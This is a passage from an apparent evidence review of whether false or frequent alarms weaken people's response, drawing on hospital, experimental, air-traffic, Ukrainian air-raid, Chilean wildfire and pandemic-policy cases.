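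*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from Istanbul. For 15 days, nurses in one intensive care unit had a card under each monitor reminding them how to check settings and handle alarms. Their response times fell by 15–23%, while response times in three other units didn't improve. Repeated alarms fell by only 8–10%, so the card's instructions are a more likely cause of the faster responses than the drop in alarms.

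The study wasn't randomised, and the comparison figures look odd. In the units without cards, the average number of repeated alarms and its spread were identical to two decimal places before and after, which would be very unlikely in two separate 24-hour observations.

Making urgent alarms easier to recognise may work better than removing other alarms. Researchers at Ohio State University added a distinctive tone and a spoken message to alarms that needed immediate action, and nurses responded 15–59% faster, according to AONL's *Alarm customization improves nurse response times*. This suggests that nurses respond slowly partly because they can't tell which alarm is sounding, which can happen even when they fully trust the monitors.

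Better measurement would help settle the matter. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts to doctors. Only one review described how it measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides had been appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. By that standard, a nurse who ignores a harmless alarm isn't fatigued. Most existing figures, including the 49–96% override rate, don't show whether the ignored alarms were harmless or dangerous.

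### What nurses learn that the public can't

A nurse in one of the busier Swedish emergency departments hears about as many alarms in one shift as a resident of the American south-east gets tornado warnings in 50 years. When she checks an alarm, she can see from the patient within moments whether it was real. Real alarms also keep coming, and the 2017 study recorded 50 that needed action, or one for every 11 hours of video.

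With that much practice, a trained nurse can ignore most alarms and still respond quickly to the right one. The public has little chance to learn this, so the hospital evidence is a poor basis for assuming that people will keep responding to rare warnings after several false ones. It does suggest that people can keep taking the most serious alarm seriously even when lesser ones are usually wrong, provided they can tell the two apart. But they respond more slowly to everything below the top level, as with Japan's graded tsunami warnings.

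## What do controlled experiments on false alarms show?

Most controlled experiments find that false alarms make people respond less often or more slowly. The effect ranges from barely noticeable to nearly total, depending largely on what other information people have. Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other causes, which is harder in observational studies because nurses who hear more alarms may also have sicker patients, and counties with many false tornado warnings differ from other counties in many ways.

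### Breznitz's cancelled shocks

Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks, whereas most people in later experiments risked only points or small sums of money. False alarms weakened both the volunteers' fear of the next shock and their efforts to protect themselves from it, and Breznitz wanted to know whether he could separate the two effects. Three warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz used this tendency to design a further experiment that put volunteers under time pressure.

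It was reasonable for these volunteers to respond less strongly, because the threats they had experienced had been cancelled, which was good evidence that the next one would be too. Real warning systems are right at least some of the time, so later experiments mixed true alarms with false ones.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. As in Bliss's 1993 study, about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% or so responded to every alarm or to none, depending on how reliable the alarms were.

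The minority had the better strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and people can't tell which. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When only 25% of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is right 75% of the time, and answering a random 25% is again right 62.5% of the time. This assumes that a miss is no worse than a wasted response. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cost-loss threshold is 10%, and people should answer every alarm even when only 25% are true.

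People seem to match probabilities without thinking it through. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people still did this when money was at stake, even with no patterns to exploit. Many of the people who matched rated the all-or-none strategy as better once they heard it described. Those who matched also scored lower on a test of whether people question their first answer.

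Average response rates can make matching look more common than it is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students in Berlin run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. When few alarms were true, the average response rate was close to that share, as it would be if students were matching. But of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all.

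The difference would matter to anyone who runs a siren. If half a town evacuates, every resident may have had the same chance of leaving, or half of them may never leave. Sounding the siren again might get more people out in the first case but would do little in the second.

The students who ignored nearly every alarm were behaving sensibly under the scoring rules. They lost two points whether they missed a real alarm or responded to a false one, so they scored higher by ignoring an alarm that was usually false. Ignoring it also left more time for their other task. A cry-wolf effect in an experiment like this shows that people can learn from an alarm's record, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if missing a real alarm could kill them.

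### What false alarms do when the alarm is silent

Compliance concerns what people do when an alarm sounds, while *reliance* means trusting its silence enough to do something else. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm never misses a real event, people can safely trust its silence even if it often sounds for no reason.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, for a FAR of 44%. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The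 researchers told the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

| Group | Time to respond to a failure when the alarm sounded |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 seconds |
| Alarm with misses | 0.37 seconds |
| Alarm with false alarms | 1.69 seconds |
| No alarm (same trials) | 0.91 seconds |

Students with the false alarms took four times as long to respond as those with the perfect alarm. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so the delay probably came from checking the gauge first. They were also slower, and worse at telling real failures from false ones, than students who had no alarm.

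False alarms reduced reliance too. Even when the alarm was silent, these students tracked the target less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but left compliance intact. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do wider damage because people notice them at once and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable, while a miss can go unnoticed. Another possible explanation is that the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms, compared with 8 in the group with misses.

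The finding about compliance is more secure than the one about reliance. Each group had only seven or eight students, and other experiments found different effects on reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of student pilots, more false alerts lowered compliance but didn't harm the pilots' other task. In the Berlin experiment, students kept trusting a green light even when most red lights were false alarms.

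### Salting the roads

The most cited experiment on false weather warnings is from LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Students at the University of Washington played managers of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 simulated nights, they saw the forecast low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20% (the cost-loss threshold). Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

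A decision aid advised most of the students when to salt. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation, describes the same experiment in detail, with 354 students after exclusions. In an earlier version of the game, almost 60% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed it for only three nights on average before abandoning it. Explaining that the advice would save money in the long run made no difference.

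The new experiment varied how high the chance of freezing had to be for the aid to recommend salt. The threshold was 10% for one group and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Temperatures fell below freezing on the same 18 nights for everyone.

| Aid's threshold | FAR | Freezes missed | Trust (1–6) | Compliance score | Expected cost per night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
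| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students' choices matched the advice no more often than the choices of students who never saw it. Compliance was clearly lower when the FAR was 68% than when it was 64%. The gap is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

This is why people cite the experiment as proof of a cry-wolf effect. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn calling the result "the first evidence of which we are aware" from a controlled experiment on weather decisions. PreventionWeb repeats the claim without mentioning how narrow the comparison was.

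The other rows of the table support nearly the opposite conclusion. Cutting the FAR from 64% to 60% made almost no difference to compliance. Cutting it to 53%, at which point the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes, lowered compliance to the level of students who had no advice. These results give little support to the idea that forecasters can win back the public by issuing fewer warnings. Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer, even while compliance fell, so a survey about trust would have been misleading about what students were doing.

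Even the drop at 68% may not be a cry-wolf effect in the strict sense. The aid with the 10% threshold recommended salt on 11 nights when the aid with the 20% threshold didn't. On those nights the chance of freezing was too low to justify the cost of salting, and students could see from the forecast that it wasn't especially cold. If they rejected the advice only on those nights, their compliance score would fall even if earlier false alarms had no effect on them. A cleaner test would compare how the two groups responded on the 45 nights when both aids recommended salt.

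### Does stating the probability help?

Half of the students with a decision aid also saw the probability of freezing. They made better decisions, lowering their expected cost from $1,052 to $1,002 a night. This $50 improvement is slightly larger than the $44 difference between the worst and best thresholds in the table. It also didn't require the aid to miss more freezes.

The benefits for trust and compliance were smaller. Stating the probability raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and compliance from 1.06 to 1.12. Both gains were somewhat smaller than those from lowering the FAR from 68% to 64%. In the group with the most false alarms (a FAR of 68%), trust was 2.38 with the probability and 2.29 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

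Compliance in that group hardly rose either, from 1.05 to 1.06. If students could see that the chance of freezing was only 12%, they had good reason to reject the advice to salt. Stating a probability helps people follow good advice, but it also helps them notice when a warning isn't worth acting on, which may be a drawback for officials who want everyone to comply regardless.

A larger experiment tested whether people still rely on stated probabilities after many false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for a game of ten imaginary seasons. Participants started each season with 500 points and lost them if extreme weather struck while they were unprotected. They saw a forecast such as "70% extreme" and said how much they would pay for protection.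 Forecasts of 60% or more came with a warning.

For nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, a second saw forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and a third saw forecasts that often understated it. In the tenth season, all three groups saw accurate forecasts, so the researchers could compare how they responded to the same information. The overall scores in the road-salting experiment don't allow that comparison.

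| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | 349 points | 202 points |

This is a small cry-wolf effect. A FAR of about 58% instead of 25% reduced spending by 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation. False alarms didn't change what people did without a warning, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that false alarms also damage reliance.

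People discounted the warnings far less than their experience justified. In the group with many false alarms, about 42% of the warnings in the first nine seasons had been followed by extreme weather, compared with 75% in the group with accurate forecasts. Someone who relied only on that record and wanted the highest average payout would have offered about 210 points in the first group and 370 in the second, a gap of 160 points. The actual gap was 25 points. Participants had seen only seven or eight warnings each, which may have been too few to learn how unreliable the warnings were.

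The stated probabilities influenced people's offers much more than the history of false alarms did. People in the group with many false alarms offered more as the forecast probability rose, and they were just as sensitive to it as people who had always seen accurate forecasts. This is encouraging for honest forecasters, but the probabilities shown to this group had been misleading for nine seasons, so the experiment also shows that people can keep trusting unreliable forecasts.

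The effect of false alarms didn't fade during the game. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced spending in the tenth about as much as those in seasons seven to nine. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people don't regain trust in a warning once they have lost it, but the game took only about ten minutes.

Misses made people buy more protection whether or not there was a warning. The road-salting experiment may be consistent with this, even though compliance there was lowest when the aid missed the most freezes. A student who salted the road after the aid advised against it would also have lowered the compliance score, so in both experiments people may have responded to misses by taking more precautions than the forecast called for.

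It is unclear how far these results apply to tornado warnings, for which accurate probabilities can be very low. The chance of freezing in the road-salting game ranged from 8% to 51%, and the chance of extreme weather in the British experiment ranged from 15% to 85%. When a tornado warning covers a 1,000-square-mile county, there may be a 25% chance that a tornado touches down inside it. If that tornado damages 0.3 square miles, the chance that it hits a particular house is about 1 in 13,000. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk. Both figures are correct, but people might take shelter if a forecaster gives the chance for the county and ignore the warning if the forecaster gives the chance for their house.

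### When people can check the alarm

In the first Berlin experiment, students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. Manzey and his colleagues then ran a second version with 80 students who could open a menu and inspect the container. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their other task.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. They checked far more often than the payment scheme justified. When 90% of alarms were true, many students accepted them without checking, although this carried the same 10% risk of error as ignoring an alarm when 90% were false. They seem to have regarded a miss as worse than a false alarm, even though both lost them the same number of points.

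In a third experiment, the researchers made each check take about 14 seconds, and students still checked most alarms unless nearly all were true. In a fourth, they used the quicker check but added another task. Students then ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and three of the twelve in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. A heavy workload can bring back the cry-wolf effect, but in this experiment it did so only when the alarms were very unreliable.

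These results may help explain why false alarms do little to discourage hurricane evacuations, since people who doubt a warning can check a weather map. The comparison is loose, because a weather map is less conclusive than the students' check, which settled whether an alarm was real.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers can check alarms as part of their normal work, which is keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. A computer sounds a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft are about to come too close, and a controller who doubts the alert can look at both on the radar screen.

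Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 real alerts at five American facilities. About 47% of the alerts were false, close to the 44% in the Illinois joystick experiment, which Wickens had also worked on and in which false alarms had slowed students down. But at facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond late to it, and aircraft came too close to each other no more often.

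Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves and using the alert as a backup, so its reliability mattered less. The Illinois students could also check their gauge, but reading it took mental arithmetic and they had only 20 practice trials, whereas controllers spend years learning to read their screens. Controllers may also care more about avoiding a collision than students do about earning a bonus.

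The study can't completely rule out a cry-wolf effect. It has only five facilities, and so only five false alert rates to compare, and a facility with many false alerts may have busier or more experienced controllers. Some alerts also gave controllers more new information than others. If a controller has already turned the aircraft, the alert adds nothing, and the quick response to the danger is little evidence that the controller trusts the alarm.

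*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that many alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that such aircraft were flying too low. These estimates are based partly on whether controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers wrongly ignore alerts. A true alert that a controller ignored out of distrust might be counted as a nuisance.

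False alerts can also be much more common than at the five American facilities. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts that a West African control system produced over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. Controllers saw a true alert about once every five or six months, far too rarely to learn from the alerts alone which ones mattered. They could still check the radar, but an alert would give a busy controller very little reason to do so.

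## Does response fade because alerts are false or because there are many?

Most studies of false alarms can't distinguish a cry-wolf effect from alert fatigue, because a system that gives more false alarms usually gives more alarms in total. The Illinois joystick experiment had this problem, and studies of hospital monitors have it on a larger scale.

The best attempt so far to separate the two explanations uses phone records from Ukraine. People responded less and less to air-raid alerts during 2022, and the decline was about as large where recent alerts had been accurate as elsewhere. That counts against a simple cry-wolf effect, but the evidence that fatigue from repeated alerts caused the decline is fairly weak.

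### How to tell them apart

Suppose three regions have had these alerts over the past month:

| Region | Alerts | False alarms | FAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| C | 40 | 8 | 20% |

If false alarms weaken response, people in B should respond less than people in A. If the number of alerts weakens it, people in C should respond less than people in A. But C has had as many false alarms as B, so a weak response in C could still be a cry-wolf effect if people remember the number of false alarms rather than the share of alerts that were false. C's extra alerts were all true, so if people in C respond less than people in B, false alarms can't be the reason.

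### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examines 3,256 air-raid alerts from March to September 2022. Ukrainians received them through a phone app, social media and sirens. A data company supplied locations from about 17 million phones, or roughly 60% of those in the country.

For each alert, the researchers measured how far phones in the area moved, minute by minute, from 10 minutes before the alert to 30 minutes after it. Hardly anyone could have predicted the exact minute of an alert, so a jump in movement at that point is good evidence that the alert caused it. Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply after them, but the rise was much smaller in July to September than in the spring.

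Van Dijcke and his colleagues used phones' altitude data to check whether people were moving less because they had learned to shelter closer to where they were. In March and April, phones moved downwards after an alert, as they would if people were going to basements. By late summer this had almost stopped, so people had not simply replaced running to a distant shelter with going downstairs.

Ukrainians also follow a "rule of two walls", standing somewhere, such as a corridor, with at least two walls between them and the outside. To see whether more people were doing this, the researchers looked separately at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home and at phones that were moving during the alert. The response faded almost identically in both groups. This check is less convincing than the altitude check, because someone away from home may be in an office with a corridor, and a sample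 of moving phones leaves out many people who stopped to take cover.

### Did accuracy matter?

To test for a cry-wolf effect, the researchers compared areas like A and B. They calculated what share of each area's alerts had been false over the previous 14 days, and split the alerts at the median. People's response faded at a similar rate in both halves, and using the previous three or seven days made no difference. If people were adjusting to the accuracy of the alerts, their response should have faded more slowly where a larger share of alerts had been true.

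This is good evidence that people weren't tracking the recent local FAR. It doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect based on what people saw for themselves, because an alert covers a whole region, district or city and counts as true if a strike lands anywhere in it. The study's figures imply about 3,600 recorded casualties, or roughly one for each alert. If a typical alert covered a million people, each had about a one-in-a-million chance of being hurt. Even in the areas with the most accurate alerts, then, nearly every alert would have looked false to a given resident, as a correct tornado warning does to most people who receive it.

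Judging by the same arithmetic, people were probably sensible to discount some of the alerts, and this explains part of the decline. Half of the alerts lasted about an hour or more, which is a long time to spend in a cellar to avoid a risk that small. People could have learned this without deciding that the alerts were wrong.

### Did the number of alerts matter?

To test for fatigue, Van Dijcke and his colleagues split the alerts by how much time the area had spent under alert in the previous 21 days. In March and April, this made no difference to how people responded. Later, people responded less in areas that had spent longer under alert. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

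That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. According to the paper's discussion, the decline was only "marginally greater" with longer exposure, and the response also fell in areas that had spent less time under alert. People there had also heard many alerts, so fatigue may have affected everyone, but this comparison can't show that it did. Areas with more hours under alert had probably also had more false alarms in total, so the study has something like the comparison between A and C, but not the one between B and C that would rule out a cry-wolf effect.

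The phones in the sample also changed over time. The data included about 500 million location points from 17 million phones, or around 30 per phone over nine months, which is too few to follow most people from one alert to the next. Millions of Ukrainians moved during 2022. If the most frightened people left the areas under attack, the average response would have fallen even if nobody's response to alerts had changed.

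Two further results suggest that people had not stopped listening. Around Victory Day, Independence Day and another day of remembrance, the government issued nationwide warnings of likely Russian attacks in addition to the usual local alerts. The response to alerts on those days was about 50% larger than to similar alerts in the same period. People closer to the front line also responded more strongly, even within a single alert area. Those 275 kilometres from the front responded about half as strongly as those right at it.

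Everyone in an alert area gets the same alerts, with the same official record of accuracy, so neither the number of alerts nor the FAR can easily explain why people nearer the front responded more. A greater sense of danger can explain it, and those people may have been right that they were in more danger. Van Dijcke and his colleagues assume that the chance of being bombed varies little within an area, which is doubtful close to a front line.

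### What the response was worth

The study estimates that people's response to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 casualties, which it reports as 35–45% of the casualties that still occurred. The higher figure is for a scenario in which nobody would have taken cover without an alert. The lower one is for a scenario in which people without alerts would have moved as much as they did after alerts in the final months. The prevented casualties are about 26–31% of all those that would have occurred without the response.

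If people had kept responding as they did at first, a further 8–15% of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided. So the weakened response still protected people, and the decline did much less harm than having no alerts would have.

These estimates depend on a pattern from the early months, when alerts that prompted more movement were followed by fewer casualties. Part of that pattern may exist because people can travel to a shelter more easily when nothing is exploding nearby. If so, the alerts prevented fewer casualties than estimated, and the decline in response caused fewer too.

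### The Valparaíso fires

In February 2024, wildfires in Chile's Valparaíso region killed 137 people. The evacuation alerts were clearly not false alarms in general, so a weaker response to later alerts would suggest fatigue. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the response to later alerts was weaker. The study used records from about 580,000 phones on one network. It counted how many connected to each of almost 600 towers every 15 minutes and compared the counts with those from a week earlier.

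The first alert went out at 16:45 on 2 February. Within an hour and a half, connections had dropped by more than 80% in some areas. They were back to normal by about 01:00. The next day's first alert, at 10:45, had no visible effect.

Phone counts were above normal on the second day, which doesn't support the objection that many people had already left. But Elejalde and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish returning residents from emergency workers, journalists or anyone else. If the phones belonged to residents, most evacuees had come back and could have left again. Otherwise, the counts are weak evidence of how residents responded to the second day's alerts.

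The fire had also changed. Semanario Local, a Chilean newspaper, reports that it destroyed the Monte Sinaí settlement in Viña del Mar between 2 and 4 a.m. on 3 February, hours before that day's first alert. IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, reports that the region had several separate fires. Many of the second day's alerts named new places, and about 57 of the towers in the study were in areas that officials first warned on the second day. People in those areas also reacted less than people had on the first day. They may have grown tired of hearing alerts meant for others, or seen less smoke.

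Some people did respond on the second day. Judging by the index that Elejalde and colleagues use, connections in wealthier areas fell to about 40% below normal after a later batch of alerts. More than half of the towers warned that day were in those areas.

The first day presents a more serious problem. The 16:45 alert named an area served by just two towers. By 18:00, connections had already fallen by at least three-quarters at most towers, but officials didn't warn the areas around the other 58 towers on that day's list until 18:30 or later. So for most people, the alert that named their own area can't have caused the drop.

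Connections also fell in places not named in any alert, by roughly 64% in poorer areas and 90% in wealthier ones. If those drops reflected people leaving, most of the region's 1.8 million people would have left within three hours. A network failure seems at least as likely an explanation. TVyVideo's *86 Telco antennas affected by fires in Chile* reports that almost 300 antennas were out of service when outages peaked on 3 February, nearly all for lack of electricity. That peak came after the connection counts had recovered, so it doesn't prove that power cuts caused the earlier drop. But if they caused much of it, there was no mass response on the first day that fatigue could later have reduced.

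### Messages and smog alerts

Public health messages provide better evidence that the number of alerts matters by itself. The *COVI White Paper* (2020), a proposal for a Covid-19 app, cites a study by Baseman and colleagues in which each additional message in a week lowered the odds of recalling a given message by 41%. If half of the recipients remember a message that comes alone, about 37% would remember it if there were two that week, and 26% if there were three. This could happen even if none of the messages were false alarms. But forgetting a message is different from ignoring a siren, which is much harder to miss.

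People may also stop responding to repeated alerts because it gets harder to keep putting off their plans. Graff Zivin and Neidell (2009) propose this explanation in *Days of haze*, a study of outdoor leisure in Southern California when officials issued smog alerts on consecutive days. People cut back on the first day, but most of that response had gone by the second. A family can easily postpone a trip to the park from Saturday to Sunday, but postponing it again may mean waiting another week. They may therefore go on Sunday even if they believe both alerts and aren't tired of them.

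The same could be true in Ukraine. Anyone can spend one evening in a shelter, but people who do so every evening lose sleep and wages. One alert in Luhansk lasted 183 days, and nobody could have complied for that long. The Ukrainian study used time under alert to measure fatigue, but time under alert also reflects how much compliance had already burdened people.

More recent research on air pollution has looked more at how bad the air must be before people react than at repeated alerts. Berestycki and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral Responses to Wildfire Smoke*, tracked 163,000 phones during California's 2018 fire season. People began to protect themselves only when fine-particle pollution passed 50 micrograms per cubic metre, although harm starts at 10–25, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A team has studied how people react to smoke from wildfires* (2026). People in better-educated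 areas stayed home more when it was smoky, but not when it rained. This suggests they were more aware of the danger, not just more able to stay home.

Their method could also improve on the Ukrainian study. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they matched each phone's position to a map of buildings to see whether its owner was indoors. The same technique could show whether Ukrainians caught outside during an alert went into the nearest building, though not whether they then stood in the corridor.

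### Accuracy or rationing

If people respond less because alerts are false, a warning service should try to be more accurate, and it can issue true alerts as often as it needs to. If they respond less because there are many alerts, each alert makes the next one a little less effective, and officials have to ration even the true ones.

Kyiv shows how hard it can be to ration alerts. *'Hanging by a thread'* (Doluda, 2026) reports that sirens sounded for hours every day from 27 August 2026, and *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv* (Zoh, Kelm and Garasym, 2026) describes a working day broken into short stretches between alerts. The threat was real, and *Kyiv has learned to live between air raid alerts* (Meduza, 2026) reports that attacks killed dozens of civilians in the capital over the summer and early autumn. Leaving out some alerts could kill people, and making them more accurate would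 give residents little relief if most are already true.

Officials can sometimes reduce both false alarms and the time each resident spends under alert by warning one district instead of a whole region and giving the all-clear promptly. These steps would also make compliance less of a burden, which helps if that burden is the real reason people stop sheltering.

Tests, reminders and low-level notices do no harm if response fades only because alerts are false, but they reduce response to later warnings if people tire of frequent messages. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021) points out that phone owners can also switch off many kinds of emergency alert. Once they do, they won't receive those alerts, however accurate the alerts become.

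Ukraine's nationwide warnings were extra messages too, yet people responded more when the government sent them. They were rare and gave people a specific reason to think the danger was greater than usual. Nobody has tested whether they would still work if they came every week.

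## What happened when governments escalated and were later judged to have overreacted?

Someone who hears an air-raid siren can take cover or ignore it. When a government escalates its response to a threat, legislators, companies and journalists can also respond by refusing funding, suing or calling for resignations. An official overreaction may therefore do damage that isn't reflected in how many people follow the next warning.

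The best evidence of lasting damage comes from France, where seasonal flu vaccination among people at risk stayed lower for years after the 2009 swine flu campaign. In the other cases, people have claimed a loss of credibility far more often than they have measured one. Each case is also a single event with no comparison group, so nobody knows how much people would have trusted the government if it had held back.

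### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, an Army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died after falling ill, refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. Government scientists found that he had swine flu, a type they believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Investigators found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread between people anywhere else.

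Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. On 10 March 1976, advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance at 2% to 20%, but nobody argued about numbers at the meeting. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which takes months, so the advisers had good reason to order it at once, but they didn't yet have to decide whether to use it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, suggested waiting for more evidence, but so mildly that his colleagues barely remembered it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, asked for production and mass vaccination together, and later that month President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

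Reuel Stallones, another adviser, later explained the reasoning with a two-by-two table like the tornado forecaster's. In his version, public health suffered only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. A false alarm, meaning a programme without a pandemic, did no harm. Some of Sencer's staff had seen that a false alarm could do harm. One recalled expecting that without a pandemic "we'd be charged with wasting public money . . . crying wolf".

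By July, nobody had found another case of swine flu. President Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, and his senior health official said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists sensed that the odds were falling every week, but as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown.'" Officials had never said what evidence would make them stop, so they continued despite months without a new case.

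Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any previous flu season, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended vaccination on 16 December after finding a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The estimated risk was about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

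Five days after the suspension, the New York Times ran an article headed "Swine Flu Fiasco", and in February 1977 the new administration announced that it would replace Sencer. When another swine flu appeared 33 years later, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) still called the 1976 response "overwrought".

A Harvard summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's report describes "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". In the report itself, Neustadt and Fineberg were more cautious about the general public. They thought the overall effect was small and might even prove positive, because millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they added that "nobody has good information" on this. Polls showed fewer people intending to get vaccinated from mid-October. Three elderly people had just died after getting their shots in Pittsburgh, so fear of the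 vaccine is a likelier reason for the drop than the pandemic's failure to arrive.

The evidence of damage is better in Washington. In February 1978, the government asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk from flu. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". Neither of the two subcommittees responsible had approved it when Neustadt and Fineberg finished writing, though the House subcommittee was also waiting for an overdue report on legal liability, so distrust wasn't the only obstacle. Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine, but they were writing too early to test this.

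The press was quicker to forgive. In February 1977, Califano had to decide whether to release some of the suspended vaccine, because it also protected against another flu that had broken out in a Florida nursing home. He had his advisers debate the question in front of reporters and the public, then released the vaccine for people at high risk. The New York Times and the Washington Post both praised the decision, less than two months after the "fiasco" article.

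### The WHO's pandemic phases in 2009

A new swine flu virus had reached nine countries by 29 April 2009 and 74 by 11 June. That day, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared phase 6, the highest on the pandemic scale it then used.

The declaration reflected how far the virus had spread, but it also triggered vaccine spending. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) reports that several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, which took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. France decided to buy 94 million doses for 65 million people, according to *Likely Correlation between Sources of Information and Acceptability*. Most people who caught the virus had only mild symptoms, and much of the vaccine arrived after the main waves of infection. By late April 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 17,900 deaths worldwide. The true toll was much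 higher, because doctors never tested most of the people who died.

In December 2009, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, proposed an inquiry into "faked pandemics". Paul Flynn, a British politician, led the inquiry and reported that the WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, that governments had wasted large sums, and that the WHO had kept secret the names and interests of its emergency advisers. The Assembly backed a resolution on the subject by 60 votes to one, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010).

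Critics also accused the WHO of dropping severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before declaring one, which the WHO denied. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story, an Australian magazine, blamed rigid adherence to existing plans rather than a conspiracy. A separate review for the WHO, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the 1976 study, was published in 2011. It found no evidence that drug companies had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised the WHO for its needlessly complex phases and for lacking a good measure of severity. In 2013, the WHO cut the phases to four and told governments to act on their own assessments of risk, not on the global phase.

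### Trust and vaccination after 2009

Flynn feared a "plummet in confidence" in health institutions, and researchers in several countries collected data that bear on this.

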